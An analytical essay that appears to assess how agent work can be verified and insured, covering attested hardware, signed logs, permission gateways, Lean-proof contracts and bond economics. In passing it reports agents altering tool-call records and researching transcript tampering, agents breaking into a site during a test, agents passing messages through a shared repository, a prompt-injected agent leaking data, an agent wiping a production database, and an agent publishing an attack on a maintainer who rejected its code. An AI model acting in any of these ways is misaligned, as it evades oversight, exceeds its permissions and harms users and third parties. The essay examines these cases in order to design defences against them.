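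Alves and colleagues list the operator that runs the model in EigenAI among the parties that never see readable text, although by their own description the operator encrypts the request and the output. An outside auditor checks hashes and signatures without reading any text. This privacy is a selling point for honest customers, but it also helps criminals, because the auditor can't tell a receipt for a recipe from a receipt for a scam email. The system opens a request only when someone files a challenge, and in case D nobody does.

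Anthropic caught the 2025 campaign because it could see how people were using its service. A provider could still monitor encrypted conversations by running a misuse filter inside the protected hardware, which could attest to the filter as well as the model. The filter would flag a few conversations while the rest stayed private. But someone has to decide to include it, and a filter that looks at one conversation at a time would probably have had trouble detecting this campaign, because the attackers had split it into innocent-looking tasks.

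An open model may have no provider to monitor its use. Its public weights make re-execution easy, but they also let an attacker retrain the model until it stops refusing harmful requests and then run it on rented machines.

### What Ethereum's standard concedes

People from the Ethereum Foundation, MetaMask, Coinbase and Google drafted the Ethereum standard ERC-8004, according to Biometric Update's *No trust required with 8004, a new Ethereum protocol for trustless agents*. They have a strong incentive to make large claims for it, yet its security notes concede that it "cannot cryptographically guarantee that advertised capabilities are functional and non-malicious". The notes offer customer ratings, validation and attestation by trusted hardware to help with this.

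Case D passes all three checks. The fraudulent firm rates the agent highly, a validator that re-runs the job gets a matching result, and the hardware attestation correctly confirms that the advertised program ran. Together, these checks give a customer decent grounds for thinking that an agent works as advertised. They cannot show that it is harmless, because the people it might harm do not rate it, validate it or order the attestation.

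A developer in the *ERC-8004* thread describes part of this problem: most validators answer the question "was this computation reproduced correctly?", but the agent economy also needs validators that answer "should this action happen?". The developer runs a validator of the second kind, and the developer's own trading bot requests a verdict from it before every trade. A typical verdict might be "caution", with a score of 78.

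This addresses the right question, but the answer is an opinion. The developer concedes that nobody can objectively slash a validator for a single bad judgement, as they could for a wrong re-run, and proposes that validators publish each verdict before the outcome is known so that customers can see their record. The thread also contains a warning that both kinds of result look alike in the registry, so an opinion could pass for a re-run unless everyone agrees on labels. The main difficulty with misuse is that a fraudster would not request a review. The developer says the request usually comes from the party that will bear the consequences of the action.

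### What verification adds to safety

The best argument for verification as a safety measure is that customers can check that they are getting the model evaluators tested, so the test results apply to the model they use. *AViD Workshop 2026* points out that evaluation results may no longer apply once the developer has modified the model. Anchuri and colleagues mention a worse possibility, fairwashing, in which a provider shows auditors an unbiased model and serves its users a biased one. Proofs that users check against the audited model's C would prevent this.

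How useful this is depends on the tests. If the sabotage in the coding example appears in one request in a million, 10,000 random tests would miss it 99% of the time. The proofs would then connect the service to a clean report on a sabotaged model. Testers may also have examined the model alone, while the customer gets an agent with access to the customer's email and bank account.

If a proof covers an integer copy of the model, evaluators should test that copy, because it behaves a little differently. Solberg reports that the integer version of Qwen2.5-32B is somewhat worse than the original at predicting real text, with 8.3% higher perplexity. With one of the newer Qwen models, most of the drop in performance on an arithmetic test came from a change in answer style.

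Verification also preserves evidence. A signed receipt makes it very hard for a provider to alter the record of a job after something has gone wrong. Exact re-execution lets investigators test what caused the failure. In case C, they could delete the suspicious sentence from the address field, run the job again with the same seed, and see whether the agent still emails the table. If it does not, they have good evidence that the sentence caused the leak. Without reproducible runs, they would have to repeat the test many times to rule out chance.

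A hash is useless as evidence, however, if nobody kept the text. At the AViD workshop, Anjay Friedman of the research organisation RAND led a discussion of how to log a model's inputs and outputs securely so that someone could sample and recompute them later, which suggests that the problem is still open. Someone must also have a reason to look at the evidence and the power to demand it. The firm in case D will not volunteer its records, so its victims would have to get them through a court or the police.

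Verification can stop a provider from quietly replacing the tested model with one that lacks its safeguards. The provider might do this to save money, or an employee or intruder might do it without permission. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* describes a subtler case, in which a company alters its replies to one demographic group, one political party or even one person, perhaps because a government has pressured it. At present, outsiders would find this very hard to detect. With proofs tied to a public C, the targeted person could at least discover that a different model was answering.

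This protection is fairly strong where the proof is exact, because retraining a model to remove its refusals changes the weights and therefore C. It is weaker with approximate checks. A model without refusals answers most ordinary questions much as the original does, so the path checks of Anchuri and colleagues may not catch the change.

It also protects only people who want the safeguards. If the provider and the customer both prefer a model without them, the provider can publish that model's C and prove every reply against it. To prevent this, someone outside the deal has to decide which models a provider may serve.

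## Checking an agent's work and conduct against written terms

The firm paid $2,000 for a working database and also expected the agent to keep the data private. If premise 3 holds, the firm can write both expectations as terms and have someone check the result against them, without knowing which model did the work.

### Objective and subjective terms

Hua and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon, who designed verifiable agent insurance, call a term objective if it is a formal rule that someone can verify, such as "never send money to account 183509". A subjective term, such as "never send money to people I don't like", needs interpretation. The contract for the database job might include two of each:

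- Objective: every customer number in the old database appears exactly once in the new one.
- Objective: the agent emails nobody outside an agreed list.
- Subjective: the agent merges duplicate customers sensibly.
- Subjective: the agent takes reasonable care of the customers' data.

A program can test the objective terms by comparing customer numbers and checking a log of sent emails. Judging whether merging two customer records was sensible is harder, because John Smith and J. Smith at the same address might be one man or a father and son.

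Some terms can be checked objectively only if the software keeps the right records. "The agent deletes nothing without the firm's approval" is easy to check if an employee approves each deletion by clicking a button. If the employee types "fine, tidy it up" into a chat, someone has to decide which deletions that covered.

Work can also pass an objective test and still be poor. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) examines code changes that AI agents wrote to fix real software bugs. All the changes passed the benchmark's automated tests, but the people who maintain the software would have rejected roughly half. A contract that paid for passing the tests would have paid for all the changes. The study probably understates how useful the agents, which dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, are, because they had no chance to revise their work after feedback.

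The evidence about rules of conduct is more encouraging. According to *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026), ordinary program code could enforce 74% of the security and safety requirements in three agent benchmarks, often with something as simple as checking the inputs to a request. However, that figure counts only requirements that somebody had already written down, and it weights trivial and vital ones equally.

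### Insurance against broken promises

Verifiable agent insurance handles objective terms only. An agent's requests to other software, known as tool calls, pass through the harness, the software that connects the model to its tools, and the scheme keeps its records there. It works like this:

1. The provider writes each promise as a predicate, a small program that reads the record of a job and returns "satisfied" or "violated". It also sets the parameters (such as the list of permitted addresses) and the payout, and deposits money in a smart contract. The contract stores hashes of the predicate and its parameters, so the provider cannot change them later.
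2. While the agent works, the recording software logs each tool call, its inputs, its reported result, and any approval the user gave.
3. After every entry, the software signs a hash covering the whole log so far and sends it to the user. Before each call, it also signs an announcement of the call and waits until the user's software has stored it. By default it posts a hash to a blockchain every ten entries or 30 seconds.
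4. A user who thinks the agent broke a promise files a challenge, with a bond and the latest signed hash.
5. The provider has three days to send the log to an independent verifier, who checks it against the hashes and runs the predicate.
6. If the predicate returns "violated", the smart contract pays the user and returns the bond. If it returns "satisfied", the provider gets the bond.

The user also wins if the provider sends no log, or one that does not match the hashes. This gives the provider a strong reason to keep good records, but it means that a payout does not prove the agent misbehaved.

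In case C, the log would show an email to an address that was not on the list, and the firm would collect. Checking the predicate does not require detecting the instructions planted in the database. Hua and colleagues make the same point about an attack in which someone hid a payment instruction in Morse code, had the chatbot Grok decode it, and received about $150,000 from a linked crypto wallet. A cap on payments would have applied no matter how the attacker persuaded the model.

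The signed hashes matter because the provider stores the log and can delete entries from it. The researchers filed 16 test challenges on Base, a network built on Ethereum. In two of them, the agent had written a file outside its permitted folder, and the provider had deleted the entry before posting any hash. Only the user who had kept a signed hash won. The system adds less than 80 milliseconds to each tool call and less than a cent in fees to each session.

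### How many violations it caught

The team tested the scheme on three benchmarks. AgentDojo plants malicious instructions in the data an agent reads. In τ³-bench, agents serve customers of an airline and a shop under a written policy, and in ClawsBench they do office tasks. The team first used the records each benchmark already kept. For τ³-bench and ClawsBench, they then changed the software to record more, for example by adding a tool the agent uses to ask the customer to approve an exact action.

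| Benchmark | Runs with a violation | Caught with original records | Caught with better records | False alarms, original records | False alarms, better records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 427 | 399 (93.4%) | Not retested | 16 of 194 | Not retested |
| τ³-bench | 274 | 49 (17.9%) | 164 (59.9%) | 1 of 53 | 1 of 53 |
| ClawsBench | 8 | 3 (37.5%) | 3 (37.5%) | 3 of 51 | 5 of 51 |
| All three | 709 | 451 (63.6%) | 566 (79.8%) | 20 of 298 (6.7%) | 22 of 298 (7.4%) |
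| Without AgentDojo | 282 | 52 (18.4%) | 167 (59.2%) | 4 of 104 (3.8%) | 6 of 104 (5.8%) |

The scheme caught 63.6% of violating runs, and 79.8% with better records, but without AgentDojo those rates fall to 18.4% and 59.2%. On AgentDojo, the researchers knew what the attacks were, and one of their promises forbade messages containing the specific phishing link that the benchmark's attacker uses. No real provider could have written that promise in advance. Nineteen others allowed payments, emails and so on only to destinations that the test environment listed before the attack. A real provider could write promises like these, and they work well against an attacker who wants the agent to send something to a new address.

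The 18.4% is so low mostly because the τ³-bench agents obtained customers' consent in ordinary conversation, which a predicate can't evaluate. Recording approvals as data exposed violations in 136 runs. Of the 110 τ³-bench runs that the scheme still missed, 81 depended on whether the agent had a source for what it told the customer, and 17 on whether the request was one the agent could handle. To check these, a person or a trusted model would have to interpret the conversation.

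The reference labels are also uncertain. For τ³-bench and ClawsBench, three language models voted on whether each run contained a violation, and two people checked a sample of 30 runs from each benchmark. The people agreed with the models on 27 of the τ³-bench runs and 24 of the ClawsBench runs. The people found five violations in the ClawsBench sample, only one of which the models had found. ClawsBench may therefore contain many more violations than the eight in the table, and the 37.5% detection rate is unreliable.

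Most of the false alarms occurred when the user gave permission in plain language. In one AgentDojo task, the user asked the agent to email hotel details to his wife and gave her email address. The predicate flagged a violation because the address was not on the structured list. Others came from applying rules too literally. One rule required the agent to read a document before sharing it outside the company, and the predicate enforced this rule even though the user had named the file and asked the agent to share it.

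These errors would cost the provider money. If one job in 100 broke a promise, and the error rates with better records and without AgentDojo also held for real customers, the scheme would catch 59 real violations in 10,000 jobs and raise about 570 false alarms. A user whose agent had done what he asked could then file a challenge and expect to win. In practice, providers would probably promise less, or set payouts low enough to make such claims worthless.

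### What the log leaves out

All of these results assume that the log is accurate when it is first written. Hua and colleagues assume that the provider installs the recording software correctly at every point where the agent can act, and that the agent cannot bypass it. But agents sometimes interfere with their records. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during a security test. METR's investigators found agents researching how to tamper with their transcripts, and in about 7% of the transcripts they reviewed, agents had altered what their tool calls returned.

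Many systems protect logs with a hash chain, which *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes. Each row contains a hash of its own contents together with the previous row's hash, so changing one row breaks the links after it. A person who controls the whole table can rebuild every link, so someone has to store the latest hash elsewhere. Together, the chain and the stored hash show whether anyone has edited the log, but not whether the software recorded everything.

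Suppose one agent emails the stranger without recording it and another never sends the email. Their logs of the database job are identical, as are the hashes and signatures, so no test of the logs can tell them apart. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) proves this and cites an experiment in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into the log that a harness kept about itself. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the harness flagged all 28. In case C, the equivalent of the outside log would be the mail server's list of sent messages, provided that the agent has no other way to send one.

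Designers of logging systems know about this limit. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a log that posts its hashes to a blockchain, lists completeness as something the system does not try to guarantee. Entries can also be lost without anyone cheating. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) reports that when two programs wrote to the same log at once, 9.66% of the records were silently lost, and with eight programs the loss was 31.32%.

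A complete log can still contain too little detail. Coding agents often work through a shell, a tool that runs any command they type. In one case that Hua and colleagues examine, an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ran a faulty delete command on the user's home directory. A promise can require the user to approve the exact command, but the log does not show which files the command will delete.

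### Checking permission before each action

A log is more complete if the agent cannot act without creating an entry. *Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026), a design from the company AlphaBitCore, enforces this by splitting the agent system into parts. A written contract specifies who authorised the job, what the agent may do, and for how long. The AI planner can only propose actions. A gateway compares each proposal with the contract and signs a decision to allow or deny it. Only a component called the effector holds the passwords and keys needed to change anything, and it must get a sealed log entry from a recorder before it acts.

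Afterwards a validator checks five conditions:

- A valid contract authorised the job from the start.
- The gateway allowed every action that had an effect, and each stayed within its permitted scope.
- Nothing changed as a result of a denied proposal.
- The hashes and signatures in the log are intact and in order.
- Each entry matches the recorded model version, policy, tools and inputs.

If all five hold, the system issues a certificate, which other software can require before the next step begins. In case C, the contract would allow the agent to read the old database and write to the new one, and the gateway would block the email.

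The designers tested two attacks on a prototype, bypassing the gateway and altering the log, 10,000 times each. The validator rejected every tampered log and accepted every clean one, and the checks added about 2.7 milliseconds to a job. Rhodes and Kang say this confirms that the mechanism works but doesn't establish that it is secure, because the attacks broke links that the validator was built to check.

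The design works only if nobody but the gateway holds the access credentials. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, which sells software to car rental businesses. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* (2026), the founder blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. One request to the hosting company, Railway, could erase the data and the backups without confirmation, and access tokens with broad permissions let the agent reach from one environment into another. A stray token like this would let an agent bypass the gateway, so the deletion would never enter the log and the validator might certify the job as clean. Rhodes and Kang list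 leaked credentials among the failures that their security proof cannot rule out.

Their gateway also has no opinion about the contract. They write that a contract authorising harmful actions yields a valid record of harmful actions.

### Requiring a proof for each action

Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) go further in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*. Their contract states what must remain true throughout the job, and the agent has to prove that each tool call will keep it true. In their example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to book three nights in hotels and obtain a visa. Under the contract's three clauses, the agent may commit at most €2,000 including fees, send the passport only to the consulate, and book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.

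The agent works inside a program called the Airlock, which holds the passport and a €300 payment for the agency. Each request must include a proof in Lean. The Airlock itself works out the statement to be proved, checks the proof, and makes the call only if the proof is valid. Let C be the clauses, and let D(i, s, s′) mean that the tool, given input i in state s, could bring about state s′ at some point during the call. In simplified form, the agent must prove the following:

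*For every state s that fits what the agent can see and satisfies C, D allows at least one outcome, and every s′ with D(i, s, s′) also satisfies C.*

The first condition stops the agent from getting a call through merely because the tool's description does not cover it. (The full version also allows for changes while the Airlock is checking the proof.)

Suppose the agent has committed €900 and wants to book a second hotel for at most €1,100 including fees. Its total commitments cannot exceed €2,000, so it can prove that it will stay within budget. If the maximum price were €1,200, the total could reach €2,100 and the agent could not prove this. Within the budget, it may divide the money however it likes. When the agent proves that it has booked all three nights and that the consulate has granted the visa, the Airlock pays the agency without asking the family. If the consulate refuses the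 visa or 30 days pass, the family gets its €300 back.

The Airlock prevents breaches, while verifiable agent insurance pays compensation after they happen. If a malicious email instructs the travel agent to send the passport to another address, the Airlock blocks the request because the address is not the consulate's. Under the insurance scheme, the passport would go to a stranger and the family would receive some money afterward.

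The clauses can cover anything the contract can define precisely from what the tools report, such as spending, recipients, dates and past events. For judgements, the parties appoint an "expert", perhaps an AI model with a fixed prompt, and agree to treat its verdict as the truth. The hotel ratings work this way, replacing the subjective "a good hotel" with the objective "a hotel that the expert rated at least 7". The Airlock stores each rating so that the agent cannot keep asking until it gets a higher one. The family bears the risk that the expert is wrong, and Ciliberto and colleagues note that a hotel could write its description to win a favourable rating.

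They prove that the clauses hold at every moment from the start of the contract to the end, even if the agent is malicious, but the proof needs several assumptions. The parties have to trust these things:

- The proof checker accepts only valid proofs.
- The Airlock runs as designed, and its automatic steps between the agent's calls also respect the clauses.
- The description of each tool covers everything the tool might do.
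- The Airlock's records match the world. If a hotel charges a fee that the records omit, the family can overspend while every proof remains valid.
- The agent has no way to act except through the Airlock, so a stray access token would be as dangerous here as in the gateway design.
- The clauses capture what the parties want.

The main attraction of this approach is that nobody has to trust the agent. The parties still rely on other assumptions, but they can examine those once and then use any agent. The hardest assumption to examine is that the clauses capture what the parties want. Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of a travel contract that requires a flight and a hotel but doesn't require their dates to match, so the agent could satisfy every clause and arrange a useless trip. They suggest using AI to draft clauses and to search for absurd outcomes that the clauses would allow.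 This seems sensible, but they have not tested it.

They have not measured how the system performs in practice either, including whether agents can find proofs in time and what resources that takes. An agent that never finds a proof does no harm, but it also gets no work done. General-purpose tools would probably be a problem, because an accurate description of a shell would have to include the possibility that a command might do almost anything to the data within its reach. Few commands would then have a proof, so a database agent would need narrower, accurately described tools.

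### The four cases

All of these schemes handle Case A easily. When nothing arrives, the agent fails any rule about delivery. Under a proof-carrying contract, it could not prove that it had finished, so the firm would get its money back at the deadline.

In case B, the agent has misread dates that put the day first. Its output still passes the rule that every customer number must appear exactly once. A rule that each new date must equal the old one, read with the day first, would catch every mistake. But to write that rule, the firm would have to know that the old database puts the day first and think to mention it, in which case it would probably have told the agent. Without this knowledge, the firm could still write some useful general rules, such as one that rejects joining dates from before the firm existed. Checking 50 records by hand might work even better.

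The checks work best in case C. If the agent emails the table to an unlisted address, the insurance scheme pays the firm once the firm notices the leak and files a challenge, while the gateway and the Airlock stop the email. The table could still leak by a route the terms allow. OpenAI reported that some of its agents left messages for each other in a software repository they had permission to use. Hua and colleagues point out that a list of permitted destinations would have allowed this, and that the promise would have needed to allow reading from the repository but forbid writing to it. The leak could also happen inside a script that the log records only as a command the agent ran.

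In case D, the firm helped write the terms, and the agent follows them. Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge that an agreement can benefit its parties while harming others, and suggest that some contracts should need extra approval or disclosure before an Airlock will enforce them. They leave open who would have the authority to decide.

Some harms aren't covered because nobody thought to write a term about them. In February 2026, an agent offered a code change to matplotlib, a free charting library. When a maintainer rejected it, the agent published an article attacking the maintainer. Of the nine incidents that Hua and colleagues examined, this is the only one that doesn't fit any of their promises. A log could record the whole article, but their predicates cannot test whether it is defamatory. Even if one could, the payout would go to the agent's user, because the maintainer was not a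 party to the agreement.

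## Escrow, bonds and stakes: what they deter and what they pay

When a log or a re-run proves a breach, the provider forfeits its bond. Premise 4 is that the money at risk is enough both to deter a breach and to compensate for one. These are separate tests, because deterrence depends on what the provider gains from a breach, while compensation depends on the harm to the firm and everyone else.

### When a stake deters cheating

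Let G be the provider's gain from cheating, S its stake, and q the chance that someone catches the cheating and proves it. A provider that cheats gains G and expects to lose q × S. A provider that cares only about money will therefore stay honest if

*q × S > G, or equivalently S > G ÷ q.*

Suppose the provider could save $200 on the database job by secretly using a cheaper model, and verifiers re-run 5% of all jobs. The stake has to exceed $4,000 to deter this, so the $20,000 bond is ample. If verifiers re-ran only one job in 200, the stake would have to exceed $40,000 and the bond would be too small.

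Escrow works well in case A because the firm always notices when nothing arrives, so q is 1. The provider loses a $2,000 fee, which is presumably more than it saves by not doing the work.

A provider can escape punishment because nobody catches it (low q) or because it has little to lose (low S). Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, point out that writers on accident law have used "disappearing defendant" and "judgment proof injurer" as synonyms, although the first escapes and the second cannot pay. A larger stake can make up for weak detection, but only if the provider can afford it.

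An honest provider can also lose its stake, with some probability f. If cheating raises that probability to q, a stake S deters cheating that gains G only if (q − f) × S > G. Verifiable agent insurance caught 63.6% of violating runs and raised false alarms on 6.7% of the others. At those rates, the stake would have to be about 1.8 times the gain if every customer filed a claim. If the verifiers did no better than chance, f would equal q, and no stake would deter cheating.

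The formula also assumes that each job has its own stake. A provider that used the cheap model on 1,000 jobs before anyone checked would save $200,000 and could lose only a single $20,000 bond. It might also lose future business, which works like a larger stake but deters an established company much more than a provider that can start again under another name.

### The judgment-proof problem

Most of the harm that agents do is probably accidental, and the provider could have made it less likely by spending more on testing and safeguards. Suppose a provider's agents handle payments for many firms, and each year there is a 2% chance of a failure that does $10 million of harm. Safeguards costing $100,000 would cut the chance to 0.5%, reducing the expected harm from $200,000 to $50,000, so the provider ought to buy them. But if the provider can lose only $1 million, it skips the safeguards because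 they reduce its own expected loss by only $15,000, from $20,000 to $5,000.

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out the general theory of such judgment-proof parties. In the version of the model in Shavell (2005), *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, a party with assets y that might cause harm h chooses its level of care x to minimise

*x + p(x) × min(y, h),*

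where p(x) is the chance of harm. Once y is below h, a larger harm makes no difference to the party's choice. The less it has, the less care it takes.

A bond of size S makes the provider take a single precaution if S > c ÷ (q × d), where c is the cost of the precaution, d is how much it lowers the chance of harm, and q is the share of breaches detected. In the example, the bond must exceed $100,000 ÷ 0.015, or about $6.7 million, if every breach is detected, and about $13.3 million if only half are.

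| Most the provider can lose | What the safeguards save it, if every breach is detected | What they save it, if half are |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $15,000 | $7,500 |
| $5 million | $75,000 | $37,500 |
| $6.7 million | $100,000 | $50,000 |
| $10 million | $150,000 | $75,000 |
| $13.3 million | $200,000 | $100,000 |

The $6.7 million bond is enough to deter carelessness if every breach is detected, but it would leave $3.3 million of the harm unpaid. If only half of breaches are detected, even a provider that could pay the full $10 million would skip the safeguards, because they would reduce its expected payments by only $75,000, which is less than they cost. The bond would then have to be $13.3 million, which is more than the harm. But if customers received the whole bond, they would profit from a breach and might try to provoke one.

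The incentive also depends on the rule for losing the money. Shavell proves that negligence gives a stronger incentive than strict liability at the same level of assets, because a careful provider owes nothing under negligence but still pays under strict liability. In the example, a provider under a negligence rule compares the $100,000 cost of safeguards with 2% of whatever it can lose, so it buys them once it has $5 million at stake. A program that seizes a stake after any breach, however careful the provider was, works like strict liability. Getting the stronger incentive requires someone to judge the provider's care.

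Having little to lose can also lead a provider to offer a service that nobody should offer. Suppose the payment service is worth only $50,000 a year in total, and the provider collects all of it. The service does $200,000 of expected harm without safeguards, while safeguards and the remaining harm together cost $150,000. Both figures exceed the service's value, so it should not exist. But the provider with $1 million expects to lose only $20,000 a year, so it makes $30,000 and keeps offering the service.

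A small effect works in the other direction, though it is slight when accidents are rare. Victims cannot take money that a provider has already spent on safeguards. Trout (2025) explains in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, citing the economist T. Randolph Beard, that this makes care effectively cheaper for a provider with few assets. In the example, the provider that spends $100,000 has only $900,000 left to lose, so the safeguards save it $15,500 instead of $15,000.

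Trout reports that studies of environmental liability find strong evidence of the judgment-proof problem. According to Trout, one of these studies, on drilling, found that compulsory insurance improved outcomes. Large companies face the same problem when the possible harm is large enough.

### What a large bond costs

One remedy would be to require every provider to post $6.7 million. In a 2005 article, Shavell studies a similar rule, which bars anyone without a minimum level of assets from a risky activity. The rule keeps out the parties that would take the least care, but also some that ought to take part. Suppose a start-up with $1 million offers a payment service worth $500,000 a year. Even without safeguards, the service does only $200,000 of expected harm a year, so excluding the start-up costs society $300,000 a year.

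Shavell proves that the best minimum asset requirement is always lower than the possible harm. A party whose assets fall just short of the harm already has nearly the right incentives, so excluding it prevents very little harm and loses some useful activity.

A deposit has an advantage over a rule about assets. Shavell notes that owners can shield assets from liability, and a lawsuit gives them time to do so, but money already in a smart contract stays there. An outside backer can post the deposit for a start-up, but then the backer bears the loss, and the start-up has a reason to take care only if the backer charges it more for being careless.

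Posting money is also expensive. In the example, the safeguards are worth $150,000 and cost $100,000, so society gains $50,000 a year if the provider buys them. If a $6.7 million deposit earned one percentage point less than the provider could earn elsewhere, the provider would give up about $67,000 a year. The bond would then cost more than the $50,000 gain, unless it also backed other promises.

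Smaller bonds are affordable. At a cost of 10% a year, locking up the $20,000 for the database job during a week of work and for 30 days afterwards would cost the provider about $200, a tenth of its fee. It would presumably pass some of that on to the firm. A provider with 500 such jobs at once would need $10 million to back each one separately. It will want to use one deposit for all of them, but that deposit may run out.

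### The Agentic Risk Standard

Hua and colleagues published the Agentic Risk Standard, the settlement rules proposed in *Quantifying Trust*, in April 2026. It separates the provider's fee from money that the customer has to hand over before anyone can check the result. In their example, a man named Andy wants to change 10 US dollars into Canadian dollars:

1. An assistant program acting for Andy asks a provider to do this by a deadline for a fee of $0.50. The provider asks for $2. Both sides sign the final terms, and every later step refers to a hash of them.
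2. The assistant puts the $2 fee in escrow.
3. The provider asks an underwriter to cover the $10. The underwriter may refuse, but in this case it quotes Andy a premium of $0.20 and asks the provider for $1 of collateral.
4. Andy pays the premium and the provider locks up the collateral. If either declines, the job ends unless Andy signs a statement that he accepts the whole risk.
5. The assistant and either Andy or the underwriter approve the release of the $10. (Without an assistant, approval from either Andy or the underwriter is enough.)
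6. The provider makes the exchange and submits the bank's receipt.
7. An evaluator compares the result with the signed terms. If it passes, the provider gets its fee and its collateral back. If it fails, Andy gets the fee back.
8. If the failure is one that the policy covers, Andy files a claim. The underwriter pays his loss up to the policy's limit, and the provider forfeits collateral according to the terms.

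Jobs that expose none of the customer's money skip the underwriter, and a dissatisfied customer can get back only the fee. Hua and colleagues put tax filing in this group, though they note that a filing error can lead to penalties and audits. The database job would probably count as fee-only too, so if the agent destroyed the database, the firm would get back only its $2,000 fee. Hua and colleagues say they focus on money to keep the loss model clear. They think the standard could extend to other assets, but the details would vary a lot by case.

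The standard leaves pricing to the underwriter. For their simulation, Hua and colleagues use a simple rule. Let M be the customer's money, p̂ the underwriter's estimate of the chance of a covered failure, and λ the loading, which pays for capital, costs and profit. The underwriter asks for a share σ of M as collateral and charges the premium Π:

*σ = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × (p̂ − m)))*

*Π = p̂ × (1 − σ) × M × (1 + λ)*

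The share σ is one half when p̂ equals the midpoint m, and s sets how steeply σ rises around m. The premium covers only the part of M that the collateral does not.

Suppose M is $1,000, the midpoint is 20%, the steepness is 10 and the loading is 20%. If the underwriter expects one job in ten to fail, σ is 1 ÷ (1 + e), or about 0.269, so the provider posts $269. The fair premium is 10% of the remaining $731, or $73, and the loading raises it to $88. If the job fails and the money is gone, the customer gets $1,000, with $269 from the provider and $731 from the underwriter.

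| Estimated chance of failure | Provider's collateral | Customer's premium |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $269 | $88 |
| 30% | $731 | $97 |
| 50% | $953 | $28 |

The riskiest job has the lowest premium because the provider's collateral covers nearly all of the potential loss, so a low premium is not a sign that the provider is safe.

Collateral alone does not deter theft, even if everyone knows who did it, because σ is always below 1 and the collateral is therefore always less than the customer's money. A provider rated at 10% could take the $1,000 and lose $269 plus its fee. The underwriter reimburses the customer and then needs some other way to make the provider pay, probably a lawsuit.

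### A simulated market

Hua and colleagues tested these rules on 5,000 simulated jobs. For each job, a program drew the amount of money and the provider's chance of failure, which averaged 15%. Customers bought cover if the premium was lower than their expected loss. Providers usually accepted small collateral demands and refused large ones. When a provider refused, the customer went ahead uninsured half the time and cancelled the job the other half.

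When the underwriter knew the true risks, raising the loading from 0 (no margin) to 1 (twice the fair premium) cut the share of customers who bought cover from 44.6% to 12.6%. Customers' losses were 61% lower than in a market with no underwriter when the loading was 0, and 24% lower when it was 1. The underwriter lost 1,412 with no loading, made 3,419 at a loading of 0.1, and did best at 0.6, where it made 9,431.

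Hua and colleagues conclude from the 1,412 loss that an underwriter needs a positive loading. That seems right, because without one it has no cushion when the random draws go badly. But the figure is mostly luck. By their formula, an underwriter that knows the true risks breaks even on average at zero loading, and another set of draws could have left it ahead.

Mistakes about risk cost much more. When the underwriter missed every risky job, it put all risks at zero and charged nothing. 82% of customers took the free cover, and the underwriter ended with a deficit of 67,483. Customers did best when the underwriter missed most of the risk, with losses down by as much as 91%, but only because the simulated underwriter kept paying claims after its money ran out, which a real one would not do. Hua and colleagues recognise that estimating risk is harder than designing the settlement rules.

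They chose the failure rates and the providers' behaviour without calibrating them to data, and they do not claim that the numbers describe a real market. They also assume that everyone learns the true outcome of each job, so nobody disputes a claim and the evaluator is never wrong. This assumption removes the hardest part of case B, where the provider might blame the firm's old records.

The simulation also cannot test whether collateral makes providers more careful, because each provider's chance of failure is fixed before it posts collateral. In the runs that varied the loading, failures fell by 12–23%, but this was because some risky jobs never went ahead.

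*Quantifying Trust* has seven authors, some of whom may have a relevant commercial interest. Two work at t54.ai, which publishes the standard's code, and a third works on an agent marketplace protocol at Virtuals.

### A reserve that its owner can empty

In one example of verifiable agent insurance from Hua and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon, the provider's reserve holds 1 ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, and pays 0.1 ether for each proven violation. If the same flaw makes the agent break its promise to 1,000 customers, the first ten to file get paid and the others wait in a queue until someone adds money, which may never happen. The provider chooses the size of the reserve, and the design doesn't tie it to the number of customers.

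Hua and colleagues identify a worse problem, in which a provider that knows how to make its agent break a promise can pose as a customer, trigger the violation and collect the payout. By repeating this, it can move the whole reserve back to its own wallet before real customers file. The smart contract pays claims in the order they are filed, so the provider cannot take money that a real customer has already claimed, but customers who have not yet noticed a breach have no protection.

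The rules seem to allow an even easier method. A customer wins automatically when the provider sends no log, so a provider that had filed claims against itself could send nothing. Filing sets the payout aside immediately, and the provider would get its challenge bond back, so the scheme would cost little more than transaction fees.

Customers can check the reserve on the blockchain before they start, but the provider can empty it afterwards without the 30-day wait that applies when it retires a promise properly. Hua and colleagues point out that everyone can see the empty reserve, so a provider can do this only once before ruining its reputation. Losing its reputation will not much deter a provider that plans to disappear.

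A deposit that the provider can pay back to itself is hardly at risk, so S in the deterrence condition is close to zero. If the smart contract destroyed half of every payout, the provider could recover only half of its deposit this way. That would strengthen deterrence, but honest customers would get half as much compensation from the same deposit.

Hua and colleagues have not modelled how large reserves should be or how efficiently those reserves use capital. They mention restaking, in which the same money backs several commitments. This makes capital cheaper, but a bad event could trigger claims on all of them at once.

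### Repair first, then payment

Agents often do damage that someone can mostly undo. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects*, describe Recourse, a system that repairs as much of the damage as possible and then pays for the rest. Before the agent acts, a contract specifies what it may touch, how to repair the damage, which losses count, how to calculate the payout and how much money backs the payout.

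Suppose an agent deletes 5,000 customer records by mistake. The first step in recourse is to restore the last backup, which contains 4,800 of them. If the contract pays $1 for each lost record and $2 for each minute the database was offline, and the repair took 90 minutes, the provider owes $200 + $180 = $380. Repairing first reduces the loss and makes it easier to measure, because the system can count 200 missing records, while the parties could dispute the value of "the damage done by deleting the database".

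One of the sample contracts, for database changes, has a payout limit of $1,000 and a bond of $10,000. The bond is ten times the limit so that it can pay up to ten claims at once.

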